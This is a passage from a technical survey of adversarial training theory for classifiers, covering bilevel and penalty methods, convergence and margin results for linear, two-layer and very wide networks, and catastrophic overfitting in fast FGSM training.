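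Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, remove the points where F is not differentiable by repeatedly drawing a new q and minimising the average of F over q. In the cubic example, each q puts the jump in the slope at a different θ, so averaging spreads the jump over an interval. The averaged function is differentiable, but its gradient can still change arbitrarily fast, so the algorithm uses a second random perturbation.

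The guarantee is for a Goldstein stationary point, meaning a point θ where some weighted average of the gradients at points within a distance ρ of θ has norm at most ε. Like the test based on the Moreau envelope, this condition holds at the bottom of a V-shaped valley. For the averaged problem, the algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ρ⁻¹ iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Under further assumptions, the result also holds for the original bilevel problem with slightly larger tolerances.

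The theorem requires the lower-level problem to be strongly convex, twice continuously differentiable and restricted to a compact set. A PGD attack on a network's own loss does not meet these conditions, because the negative loss is not convex in δ. The quadratic surrogate of FAST-BAT is strongly convex for every λ > 0, but it contains the input gradient, which is not continuous in θ for ReLU networks, so the surrogate fails the smoothness condition. The theorem therefore covers an adversarial training experiment only if it uses a surrogate of this kind and smooth activations. In the reported experiments, the algorithm outperformed existing bilevel methods and was competitive with common adversarial training baselines. These results are evidence of how the algorithm performs in practice, but they do not test the theorem's assumptions.

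### Penalties and barriers

A second group of methods avoids J altogether. Let v(θ) be the smallest value of h over the allowed perturbations. The difference h(θ, δ) − v(θ) is zero when δ solves the lower-level problem and positive otherwise, so one can minimise

f(θ, δ) + γ[h(θ, δ) − v(θ)]

over θ and δ together, with a large weight γ. By Danskin's theorem, ∇v(θ) = ∇_θ h(θ, δ\*) if δ\* is unique. With δ_γ for the perturbation that minimises the penalised objective, the θ-gradient is

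∇_θ f(θ, δ_γ) + γ[∇_θ h(θ, δ_γ) − ∇_θ h(θ, δ\*)].

The bracketed term is a finite difference that approximates how the attack changes with θ. In the cubic example with λ = 1 and θ = 0.5, the exact slope of F is 0.75, of which 0.25 comes from the implicit term. With γ = 10, the penalty formula gives δ_γ = 0.472 and a slope of 0.749 without using any derivative of δ\*.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single-Loop First-Order Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, combine such a penalty with an augmented Lagrangian, which handles the constraints through multipliers and a quadratic term. They assume a strongly convex lower level with linear constraints, and prove that the values and derivatives of the reformulated objective stay close to those of F. They aim to reduce computation, noting that implicit-gradient methods for constrained problems need the lower level's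 Hessian.

A bilevel method that is first-order in the surrogate h saves less computation in adversarial training than it seems to. FAST-BAT's Hessian is λI, so avoiding it saves no computation. Its h contains the input gradient of the network's loss, so ∇_θ h contains the mixed derivatives M, and the method still needs a Hessian-vector product in f. This product is not needed if h is instead the negative training loss plus (λ/2)‖δ‖₂², as in the penalised problem of Sinha and colleagues, but λ must then exceed L_δδ.

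Constraints also complicate the analysis of penalty methods. The usual proof that the penalised objective is smooth differentiates the condition ∇_δ h = 0, which can fail when δ\* is on the boundary of the constraint set. *Efficient Penalty-Based Bilevel Methods* (2025) replaces the ordinary derivative of δ\* with a directional derivative, the rate at which δ\* changes as θ moves slightly in a chosen direction. This can exist even at a kink, where δ\* changes at different rates on either side.

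The rates depend on the type of constraint. *First-Order Methods for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* gives a method for equality constraints that needs about ε⁻² gradient evaluations. For inequality constraints, which include box constraints, its method finds a Goldstein stationary point instead and needs about d·ρ⁻¹ε⁻³ evaluations, where d is the number of parameters in θ. The factor of d is a serious problem for a network with millions of weights. Khanduri and colleagues point out that earlier Hessian-free methods avoid this factor only with precise access to the constraint multipliers and a bound on their size. They also warn that many penalty methods look for KKT points of a reformulated problem, and that a local minimum of the original bilevel problem need not satisfy the KKT conditions of that reformulation.

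A barrier keeps the attack away from the walls instead. *A Barrier-Metric First-Order Method for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a strongly convex lower-level objective smoothed in this way. Its gradient is zero at the solution, so the implicit function theorem gives J without a list of touched walls. In a box, one can subtract τ·log(r − δᵢ) + τ·log(r + δᵢ) from h for every coordinate. The mask then becomes gradual: the factor 1/λ for a free coordinate changes to

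1/(λ + τ/(r − δᵢ)² + τ/(r + δᵢ)²).

With r = 2, λ = 1 and τ = 0.01, this factor is 0.995 at the centre and 0.01 at δ = 1.99. A smaller τ brings the solution closer to that of the original lower level, but it also makes F bend more sharply where the kink was. The barrier still requires strong convexity, so it smooths FAST-BAT's surrogate but doesn't help with the nonconvex attack on the network's own loss.

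### Estimating the attack's response by finite differences

Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, drop the lower-level objective from the algorithm. Their method, LeGo-BiO, sends parameters θ to an attack program and receives a perturbation δ̄(θ), with no access to the attack's objective or its gradients. To estimate how the attack responds to parameter j, it changes only that parameter by an amount s, calls the attack again, and computes

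cⱼ = [δ̄(θ) − δ̄(θ − s·eⱼ)]/s,

where eⱼ is the unit vector for parameter j. This approximates column j of J. The product cⱼ·∇_δ f estimates the implicit part of the gradient for parameter j, and ordinary differentiation supplies the direct part. The size of s is the amount by which the parameter changed in the previous update. Changing all parameters at once would need only one extra call, but it would reveal a single number, the sum of all the reactions weighted by the changes.

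The theorem does not require strong convexity. It assumes a unique, differentiable solution δ\*(θ) and an error bound,

‖δ − δ\*(θ)‖ ≤ κ‖∇_δ h(θ, δ)‖ for every δ,

so that a small lower-level gradient implies a nearly correct attack. It also assumes that δ̄ has a bounded derivative that changes at a bounded rate. If the attack's error at update t is eₜ, the average of ‖∇F‖² over T updates is at most of order 1/T plus d times the average of eₜ². A constant error leaves a floor proportional to the number of parameters. If the error shrinks geometrically, the rate is 1/T with full gradients and 1/√T with mini-batches.

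The adversarial training experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes an unconstrained lower level, and its proof sets ∇_δ h to zero at the solution. The experiment maximises a network's cross-entropy loss over an l-infinity ball, and the gradient is not zero at a corner of that ball. In the logistic model, for example, the gradient at the worst perturbation has entries of size 0.66 and 0.33. It is also doubtful that the solution is unique, because PGD restarts find perturbations with nearly equal loss.

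The attack also responds irregularly to changes in θ. If PGD takes its usual sign steps from a fixed start, its output stays constant over small changes in θ and occasionally jumps, so a finite difference returns either zero or a jump divided by s. If each call uses a new random start, the finite difference mostly measures the difference between the starts. The proof treats the derivative of δ̄ as accurate whenever δ̄ itself is, but two attacks can be close together and respond very differently to a change in θ.

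A more basic problem is that the attacker and model use the same cross-entropy loss in this experiment, so the implicit term the method estimates is zero for an exact attack with a well-defined derivative, even with constraints. The finite differences can therefore only measure effects of the attack's inaccuracy, and PGD training without them already has the correct gradient when the attack is exact.

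A full sweep would also be too slow to be practical. It needs one attack for each of the network's 11,172,170 parameters, plus one more, which would take about three hours at a millisecond per attack. Qiu and colleagues recommend the full method for problems with a moderate number of upper-level variables and leave random subsets of coordinates, which need a separate analysis, to future work. They do not state how many coordinates the experiment queried.

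At r = 10/255 on CIFAR-10, they report the following accuracies, again with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

| Method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18 | 39.08 |
| FAST-BAT | 76.04 | 39.84 |
| FAST-AT | 73.34 | 32.56 |
| FAST-AT-GA | 71.40 | 36.44 |

LeGo-BiO roughly matches FAST-BAT, but the comparison omits PGD training, even though LeGo-BiO used PGD to generate its perturbations. LeGo-BiO also used a cyclic learning rate that ranged up to 2.0, while the other three methods used constant rates of 0.05 or 0.1. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, used a cyclic schedule for all their methods. The lead over FAST-AT could therefore come entirely from the multi-step attack or the learning-rate schedule rather than the estimated response.

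## Guarantees for linear, two-layer and very wide networks

The theorems for general losses guarantee at most a nearly stationary point, under conditions that are hard to check for a network. Other researchers start with a simple model and prove as much as they can about it, including that the worst-case loss goes to zero and which classifier training produces. Li, Fang and colleagues defend this approach in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) by arguing that their linear model, like deep networks, can fit the training data perfectly and still generalise. Mianjy and Arora's reason, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), is that they knew of no proof that a nonlinear network learns robustly, even on linearly separable data.

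### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes the score θ·x, and its loss on an example with label y = ±1 is ℓ(yθ·(x + δ)), where ℓ is convex and decreasing, like the logistic loss. As in the two-weight example, the linear step finds the exact worst perturbation, so

φ(θ) = ℓ(yθ·x − r‖θ‖\*).

The objective no longer contains an inner maximisation. The expression inside ℓ is concave in θ, which makes φ convex, and FGSM training on such a model is subgradient descent on φ. Every stationary point is a global minimum, however large the perturbation set. φ still has kinks wherever more than one perturbation attains the maximum. For an l2 attack this happens only at θ = 0, but for an l-infinity attack it happens wherever any weight is zero, because perturbing that coordinate then has no effect.

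Whether φ has a minimiser depends on the margin γ of the data, the largest distance, measured in the norm of the attack, that a hyperplane through the origin can keep from every example while classifying all of them correctly. If r < γ, some classifier withstands every attack, and scaling up its weights drives the loss towards zero without reaching it, so φ has no minimiser. If r > γ, Li and colleagues show for the exponential loss e^(−z) that φ has a unique finite minimiser, which also minimises the clean loss plus λ‖θ‖\*. Setting the gradient to zero shows that λ is r times the clean loss at that point, so adversarial training is equivalent in this case to a suitable amount of weight decay.

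### How fast the worst-case loss falls

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression under l2 attacks with r < γ. Standard theory for convex functions with kinks promises an error of order 1/√t after t steps. Here the only kink is at zero, and the gradient steps keep θ away from it, since each has a positive component along the direction of largest margin. Charles and colleagues therefore obtain a worst-case loss of order

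ln²t / ((γ − r)²t).

Once the average loss over n examples is below ln 2/n, every example has a loss below ln 2, the logistic loss at a score of zero. The classifier therefore labels every training example correctly under the attack.

Their version of the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates only after a mistake, shows why the number of steps stays moderate. Assume that inputs have length at most 1, and let u be the unit vector with the largest margin. Each update adds an attacked example, multiplied by its label, to θ. The attack can lower the example's margin along u only from γ to γ − r, so after T updates θ·u is at least T(γ − r). Because updates follow only mistakes, ‖θ‖² grows by at most (1 + r)² each time. Since θ·u cannot exceed ‖θ‖,

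T ≤ ((1 + r)/(γ − r))².

For γ = 0.2 and r = 0.1 the limit is 121 updates, compared with 25 for the ordinary perceptron. This limit depends on using the gradient step. A learner that instead picks an arbitrary separator of all the attacked examples so far may need exponentially many rounds.

Clean training can take much longer than adversarial training to reach a given margin. Charles and colleagues give an example with a single point, x = (1, 0) with label +1, and a start at θ = (0, c). With c = 3 and learning rate 1, clean gradient descent never changes the useless second weight and takes about 490 steps to move the hyperplane to a distance of 0.9 from x. Adversarial training with r = 0.9 shrinks the second weight at every step and reaches that distance in four. The published lower bound for clean training, exp(c/(1 − r)), cannot be right, because it gives about 10¹³ steps here, far more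 than the actual 490. The true number grows exponentially with exponent cr/√(1 − r²).

### Which margin the solution maximises

When r < γ, the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. Li and colleagues found that under l2 attacks it converges to the same maximum-margin direction as in clean training. The attack subtracts r from every example's distance to the hyperplane, so the same hyperplane remains best. After T steps, the error in the direction is of order 1/log T for clean training. For adversarial training it can fall to about 1/√T, but only if γ − r is set to roughly √(log T/T), which requires knowing the margin almost exactly in advance. At a fixed radius, the guarantee is again of order 1/log T.

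For other norms, the limit is the unit vector θ that maximises the smallest value of

yθ·x − r‖θ‖\*

over the training examples. Two examples with label +1, at (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), show the effect. Clean training approaches the direction (2, 1). Under an l-infinity attack with r = 1/4, the limit is (1, 0), because the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first example to zero. The robust classifier gives up some Euclidean distance to the nearest example, 0.5 instead of 0.559, and gains l-infinity distance, 0.5 instead of 0.417.

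### Large learning rates

For l-infinity attacks, the proof by Li and colleagues needs a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the input dimension. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that the weights approach the same robust direction at any constant learning rate, for logistic regression trained with full gradients and an l-infinity attack that leaves the data separable. The error in the direction is of order ln ln t/ln t after t steps, and they use their two-example dataset to show that this rate is the best possible.

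That example shows why. The attack exactly cancels the second coordinate of the first training point but leaves 1/4 in the second, so the second weight keeps growing. Its growth slows as the loss on the second point falls. The first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, so the ratio of the second to the first falls like ln ln t/ln t, which is still 0.19 after a million steps.

Large steps help reduce the loss in clean logistic regression. Feng and Paudice restate a 2024 result by Wu and colleagues that the loss may oscillate at first but eventually falls at every step, and that a learning rate proportional to the number of steps T brings it down to about 1/T². Both properties can fail in adversarial training. For any r < 2 and any T > 64/r, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the worst-case loss after T steps exceeds a constant that depends only on r, whatever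 the learning rate. If training continues, the loss also increases infinitely often.

The dataset has a single example. Its first coordinate is 2, and each of the other 16T⁴ coordinates is 1/(4T²), far smaller than the attack's perturbation. The best weight for these small coordinates is zero, but the first gradient step, with learning rate η, gives each of them the weight η/(8T²). The attacker can then use them to reduce the margin by 2ηrT², while the first coordinate can add at most 4ηT to the margin over the whole run. Both amounts are proportional to η, so changing the learning rate does not help. In later steps, the weights on the small coordinates repeatedly overshoot zero.

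This rules out a rate that depends only on the margin and the length of the inputs, like the one for l2 attacks. It has little relevance to image classifiers, because even the smallest T that the theorem allows gives about 19 million coordinates. On any fixed separable dataset, the loss still falls as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors.

### Reflecting the loss in a two-layer network

Mianjy and Arora add one hidden layer of m units with weights W. Its activation is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope s between 0 and 1. The output weights stay fixed at ±κ. The worst perturbation no longer has a closed form, so the proof has to cover PGD as well as the outer training.

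Let z be the label times the network's score on the attacked input. The usual attack maximises log(1 + e^(−z)), which is convex in z. Mianjy and Arora instead maximise the reflection of this loss about the origin, −log(1 + e^z), which is concave in z and never exceeds the 0/1 loss (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise). Training still updates the weights with the usual loss.

Both losses decrease in z, so they have the same worst perturbation, but their gradients differ in size. At z = 8 the usual loss multiplies the gradient of the score by 0.0003, and the reflected loss multiplies it by 0.9997. With the usual loss, an attack that takes plain gradient steps therefore hardly moves an input that the network classifies this confidently. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, like FGSM, is unaffected by this difference.

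The convergence proof for PGD linearises the network in its input. On each region where no unit switches, the score is linear in the input, and the reflected loss is therefore concave. At each PGD step, the proof compares the current perturbation with a good attack δ\* by means of this linear score. The comparison has an error because some units switch between the two points. To absorb it, Mianjy and Arora assume that δ\* is β-effective, which means that after rescaling W to norm 1, z is at most −β at δ\*, with

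β ≥ 2(1 − s)κ√m·r.

PGD then finds an attack of comparable strength in a number of steps proportional to r².

This condition is restrictive. The rescaled network's score can change by at most κ√m·r within the perturbation radius, so an attack on a correctly classified input can be β-effective only if the slope s is at least 1/2. With a slope of 0.01, a common choice, the guarantee covers only inputs that the network already misclassifies without an attack. The proof also assumes that two perturbations are at most r apart, but they can be 2r apart, and correcting this raises the required slope to 3/4. A corollary extends the guarantee to any positive β by shrinking κ, but this shrinks the scores in the same proportion.

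### The iteration bound and the experiments

The theorem about training assumes that every input has length at most R and that one hyperplane separates the two classes with Euclidean margin γ > r. Each update uses a fresh example. If the initial weights have norm at most ω, the expected probability that a β-effective attack exists falls to 2p or less within

64(R + r)²(1 + ωγsκ√m·p) / ((γ − r)²s²p²)

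updates. With κ = 1/√m the width drops out, so the result holds for narrow networks too. For R = 1, γ = 0.2, r = 0.1, s = 0.5, p = 0.05 and a small initialisation, this is about 12 million updates. PGD needs more steps as the weights grow, and the worst-case total cost is of order (γ − r)⁻⁴p⁻⁵. When s = 1 the network is linear, the condition on β disappears, and the theorem bounds the ordinary robust error on new data.

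The outer proof follows the perceptron argument. Each update has a positive component along one fixed direction in weight space, because the slope is at least s and the attacked example keeps a margin of γ − r. This holds for any perturbation of length at most r. The quality of the attack matters only in the last step, which extends a low loss on the perturbations PGD found to a guarantee for all perturbations.

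Mianjy and Arora trained networks with 100 ReLU units to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST. Against an ordinarily trained network, l2 PGD with r = 2 caused an error rate of 0.3% with the usual loss and 25.6% with the reflected loss. FGSM caused an error rate of 23.6% with either loss. Under the reflected attack, the error rate was 3.4% after training on the usual l2 PGD attacks and 0.8% after training on reflected attacks. So the usual PGD attack was weak mostly because of vanishing gradients.

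With more than two classes, reflection has to target a particular wrong class, and the experiments targeted the most likely one. On CIFAR-10, a residual network trained at r = 8/255 with 16 attack steps reached 48.9% robust accuracy with the usual loss and 48.8% with the reflected one. Reflection makes the proof possible, but it had almost no effect on robust accuracy in this experiment.

### Very wide networks

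Another route to convexity is to make the hidden layers extremely wide. Each weight then has to move only slightly from its random starting value to fit the data, and over such a small range the network's output is almost linear in the weights:

output(W, x) ≈ output(W₀, x) + ∇_W output(W₀, x)·(W − W₀).

Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The linearisation is in W and holds separately for each input x, so the output may still depend on x in a complicated way. It makes the loss on any fixed perturbed input nearly convex in W. It does not make the loss linear in δ, and it gives no reason to think that FGSM finds the worst perturbation.

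Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, combine this with an argument from online learning. At step t the attack picks its perturbations, and these define a loss Lₜ(W). For convex losses with gradients no longer than G, gradient descent with learning rate η satisfies

average of Lₜ(Wₜ) ≤ average of Lₜ(W\*) + ‖W₀ − W\*‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

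for any fixed weights W\*. The perturbations were chosen against Wₜ, so they cannot hurt W\* more than its own worst ones do, and Lₜ(W\*) ≤ φ(W\*). With a suitable η the last two terms shrink like 1/√T.

The attacker can be any rule that returns an allowed perturbation, even one that returns the clean input, so the loss on the left is only the loss under the attack used in training. If that attack is FGSM, the theorem guarantees a low loss only under FGSM. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM failed completely under PGD, which is consistent with the theorem.

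It remains to show that a robust W\* exists near the starting weights. Gao and colleagues assume that the infinitely wide limit contains a robust classifier and approximate it with a finite network. In the case they worked out explicitly, the width grows like (1/ε) to a power proportional to the input dimension d, where ε is the target loss. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, avoid this exponential growth in d by constructing W\* for two-layer ReLU networks. They assume that inputs have length 1 and that any two training inputs are at least a distance h apart, with h > 2r, and define the separation as γ = h(h − 2r). Their target function is

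Σᵢ yᵢ·q(xᵢ·x),

where the polynomial q is close to 1 when x is within r of xᵢ and close to 0 when x is near another training example. It acts as a lookup table for the training set.

The linear approximation has to hold for every input in the ball, because the attacker can choose any of them. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues show that, for a network of width m, the approximation fails at a given input with probability at most about exp(−m^(1/3)). This probability is small enough that a width polynomial in the input dimension d makes the approximation hold, with high probability, at every point on a fine grid of inputs.

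| Result | Network | Width, up to constants | Updates | What the best iterate achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep | H hidden layers, ReLU, weights projected back towards their start | the larger of ρ⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and d² | ρ²H²/ε² | training loss within ε of the best worst-case loss in the neighbourhood |
| Gao and colleagues, shallow | two layers, smooth activation | ρ⁴/ε² | ρ²/ε² | the same |
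| Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ) | ρ²/ε² | training loss at most ε |

ρ measures the size of the neighbourhood around the starting weights, and each theorem concerns the iterate's loss under the attack used in training. None of the three theorems shows that the weights converge or bounds the loss on new data.

The required widths are far greater than those used in practice. With two hidden layers, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the deep bound is 6.6 × 10¹¹ units per layer before constants. In the construction by Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, the width depends on the coefficients of q, which can be as large as about (48n/ε)^(100/γ). For 50,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and a generous separation of γ = 1.38, this expression exceeds 10⁵⁰⁰. They list the exponential dependence on 1/γ as an open problem, since it persists as r goes to zero, where ordinary training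 needs no such width. Some extra capacity seems unavoidable, because Gao and colleagues prove that a class of models able to fit any n well-separated examples robustly has a VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, of order at least nd. Ordinary fitting needs only about n, up to a logarithm.

### Where the arguments fail for practical networks

The proofs for linear models rely on a closed form for φ, which a network with even one hidden layer lacks. When Li and colleagues trained such a network to distinguish the digits 2 and 9, they needed 20 PGD steps per attack. Adversarial training still reduced the clean training loss faster than clean training did, as their theory predicts for linear models, but the advantage shrank as the network became wider.

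The weak step in Mianjy and Arora's proof is the claim that every update has a positive component along one fixed direction. This claim requires a hyperplane in pixel space that separates the classes with a margin larger than r, which is plausible for the digits 0 and 1 but not for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It also requires s > 0, and the iteration bound becomes infinite for the ordinary ReLU, where s = 0.

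The wide-network proofs depend on the output staying linear in the weights, but experiments by Feng and Paudice indicate that at ordinary widths the weights leave the region where these proofs apply. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with a squared loss and full gradients, and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix in the weights. If the output were linear in the weights, the sharpness would stay constant in clean training, but it generally rose until it hovered around 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In adversarial training it also rose at first, then drifted downwards while oscillating. Changing perturbations could move the sharpness even in a linear model, but when small random perturbations replaced the attack, the pattern was almost the same as in clean training.

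## Whether the loss is close to linear across the perturbation set

One gradient is enough for an attack only if the loss stays nearly linear over the whole set of allowed perturbations. No theorem establishes whether this holds for a practical network, so researchers measure it. They have found that FGSM training usually starts with a nearly linear loss but, at larger radii, can make it sharply nonlinear within a single epoch.

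### Two measures of linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest error of the linearised loss anywhere in the ball:

Γ(θ) = max |f(θ, δ) − f(θ, 0) − g·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r.

This linearity gap is in the same units as the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compare directions instead. Their gradient alignment is the average over the data of

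cos(∇_δ f(θ, 0), ∇_δ f(θ, η)), with η drawn uniformly from the box.

It is 1 if the input gradient points the same way everywhere in the box, and close to 0 if the gradient at a random nearby point is unrelated to the one at the clean input.

Gradient alignment and the gap can disagree. In the two-weight logistic model, every input gradient is a positive multiple of −w, so alignment is exactly 1 at any radius. The gap grows from 0.009 at r = 0.1 to 0.257 at r = 0.5, yet FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation in both cases. A loss with small ripples, such as 0.001·sin(10δ/r) for a single coordinate δ, can have low alignment and a small gap. Its slope changes sign several times inside the interval, so alignment is −0.06, but the gap is only 0.011 and FGSM misses just 0.0015 of loss. A small gap therefore limits how much loss a one-step attack can miss, while high alignment suggests that the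 attack moves in the right direction.

### Random starts and where they stop working

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had no robustness to PGD at r = 8/255, and for some years this counted against single-step training. "Free" adversarial training, a faster alternative to PGD training, repeats each mini-batch several times and alternates full-size FGSM steps with parameter updates. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, point out that it still took over 10 hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier and two days for ImageNet. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) says that Wong, Rice and Kolter suspected free training succeeded mainly because of how it initialises the perturbation. They therefore added a random start to plain FGSM. The resulting method, FAST-AT, was about as robust as PGD training at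 r = 8/255.

Wong and colleagues also identified catastrophic overfitting as the failure that had made FGSM training look hopeless. When it occurs, robustness to multi-step attacks falls to almost zero within about an epoch, while accuracy under FGSM jumps. The network loses its robustness even on training images, unlike in robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images declines slowly during long training.

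Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested how much the random start helps. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at every radius from 1/255 to 16/255, with five random seeds, and attacked it with 50 PGD steps from ten starting points. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and FAST-AT up to 9/255. At 10/255, FAST-AT ended with 0% robust accuracy. Stopping FAST-AT before the collapse preserved some robustness, but at 16/255 its robust accuracy was 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

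They also rejected the explanation that random starts help by making the perturbations more diverse. FGSM produces only corners of the box, whereas FAST-AT also produces interior points. When they changed PGD training to move each finished perturbation to a corner, robust accuracy was 50.64%, practically the same as the 50.48% without the change.

Their own explanation is that the random start makes perturbations shorter. If a coordinate starts at a uniformly random value, takes a step of size α up or down, and is then clipped, its mean square is

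r²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6r),

provided that the starting value does not influence the direction of the step. For α = 1.25r this is 0.789r², so the typical perturbation is 11% shorter than FGSM's and corresponds to a step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the squared length, so it falls by about a fifth. To test this, they ran FGSM without any randomness and with a step of 7/255. With early stopping, it reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for FAST-AT and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step.

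This explains the result at 8/255 well, but random starts do not help on every dataset. On ImageNet at 6/255, FAST-AT collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1% robust accuracy, compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these compute-intensive runs with other seeds.

### What happens to the gradients at the collapse

In their FGSM run at 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23. PGD accuracy on test images dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the same epoch. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the one-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one.

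The linearity gap shows the same pattern. Qin and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, varying the number of PGD steps. With one or two steps, the gap during training was on the order of 10, and the final network had 0% robust accuracy under their strongest attack. With four or more steps, the gap was on the order of 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

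Two steps can be enough at this radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 48.43% with two-step PGD. They suggest that their learning-rate schedule acted like early stopping. They also used sign steps, whereas Qin and colleagues used Adam. At 16/255, their two-step training also became unreliable, averaging 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

A very small network can collapse in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four 3×3 filters, followed by a linear output layer, at r = 10/255. Around epoch 6, PGD accuracy and gradient alignment dropped together. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and its weights kept growing while those of the other filters did not. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the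 collapse.

For a network with a single filter, the mechanism fits in one formula. The filter produces one output per image patch, and a ReLU passes on only the positive ones. If all patches have output weights of equal size, the gradient alignment for a given noise pattern is

n_both / √(n_clean·n_noisy),

where n_clean and n_noisy count the patches that are active without and with the noise, and n_both counts those active in both cases. On a clean image, the Laplace filter's outputs are mostly slightly negative, so few patches are active. Noise pushes nearly half of them above zero. With 4 active patches out of 100 before the noise, 50 after it and 2 in common, the cosine is 0.14. The input gradient at the clean image then contains almost no information about the loss a short distance away.

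The loss is close to linear at random initial weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the gradient alignment of a single-layer network is at least 0.5 at initialisation, in the limit of many filters and patches, and they measured 0.85 in the 18-layer network. Training must therefore destroy the linearity.

### Why training can destroy linearity

FGSM training reduces f(θ, δ̂), which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound falls if the network becomes more robust or if FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, and the training objective does not distinguish between the two.

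Some training images show the distortion before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls an adversarial example abnormal if the attack lowered its loss instead of raising it. The linearised loss always predicts an increase of r‖g‖₁, so the linearity gap for each abnormal example must be larger than r‖g‖₁. A few such examples appeared while the network was still robust. The paper proposes penalising the changes that the attack causes in these examples.

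Once the one-step attack becomes harmless, the network is effectively training on clean images. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed this transition by saving an FGSM-trained network every 100 mini-batches, at r = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten PGD steps fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Finer measurements showed a short warning period of 200 to 300 mini-batches before PGD accuracy dropped, during which the cosine between the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks fell from 0.79 to 0.32. A three-step attack did not reveal the collapse, since accuracy under it rose to 86%.

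Pan argues that the weights drift because the training loss does not constrain them. There was no loss barrier between the robust network, a running average of the weights, and the collapsed one. Along straight lines between them, the loss under the training attack changed by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its value.

The 7.5% change may make the loss look flatter than it is. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which with ten classes gives the correct class a target probability of about 0.64 instead of 1. The smoothed loss is then about 1.4 for a perfect fit and 2.3 for a random guess. If Pan's measurement included the smoothing, a change of 7.5% at a loss of 1.8 would be about a sixth of that range. The doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed also suggests that the collapse lowers the loss under the training attack. Pan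 acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction and shifts the running average with it, so random drift cannot be the full explanation there.

Other papers examine what the collapsed network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoored network, which responds to a trigger pattern planted in its training data. In this account, the network overfits to the FGSM pattern as if it were a trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network stops using almost all the features it had used for several classes at once. Both accounts are compatible with the loss becoming nonlinear, because a network that responds to one pattern at the corner of the box must have a loss that bends sharply between the clean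 input and that corner.

### Penalising curvature and the linearity gap

If training destroys linearity, adding a penalty might preserve it. An early proposal did not start from catastrophic overfitting at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, observed that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved as a function of the input, and asked whether reducing the curvature directly would make a network robust. Their regulariser, CURE, penalises the change in the input gradient over a short step. When the step is the FGSM perturbation, this is

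‖∇_δ f(θ, δ̂) − ∇_δ f(θ, 0)‖₂².

For a smooth loss, the difference in gradients is approximately the matrix of second derivatives times δ̂. The choice of direction matters because curvature was found to be highest along the gradient.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that CURE is about as robust as adversarial training, but Qin and colleagues found a gap under stronger attacks. They trained the same wide residual network with each method, and under their strongest attack at 8/255, CURE reached 45.43% accuracy and PGD training reached 48.79%.

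Qin and colleagues penalise the linearity gap itself. Their justification is a bound that follows directly from the definition of Γ:

φ(θ) ≤ f(θ, 0) + r‖g‖₁ + Γ(θ).

It resembles the bound from robust optimisation, but the measured gap replaces the worst-case curvature term. Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), minimises

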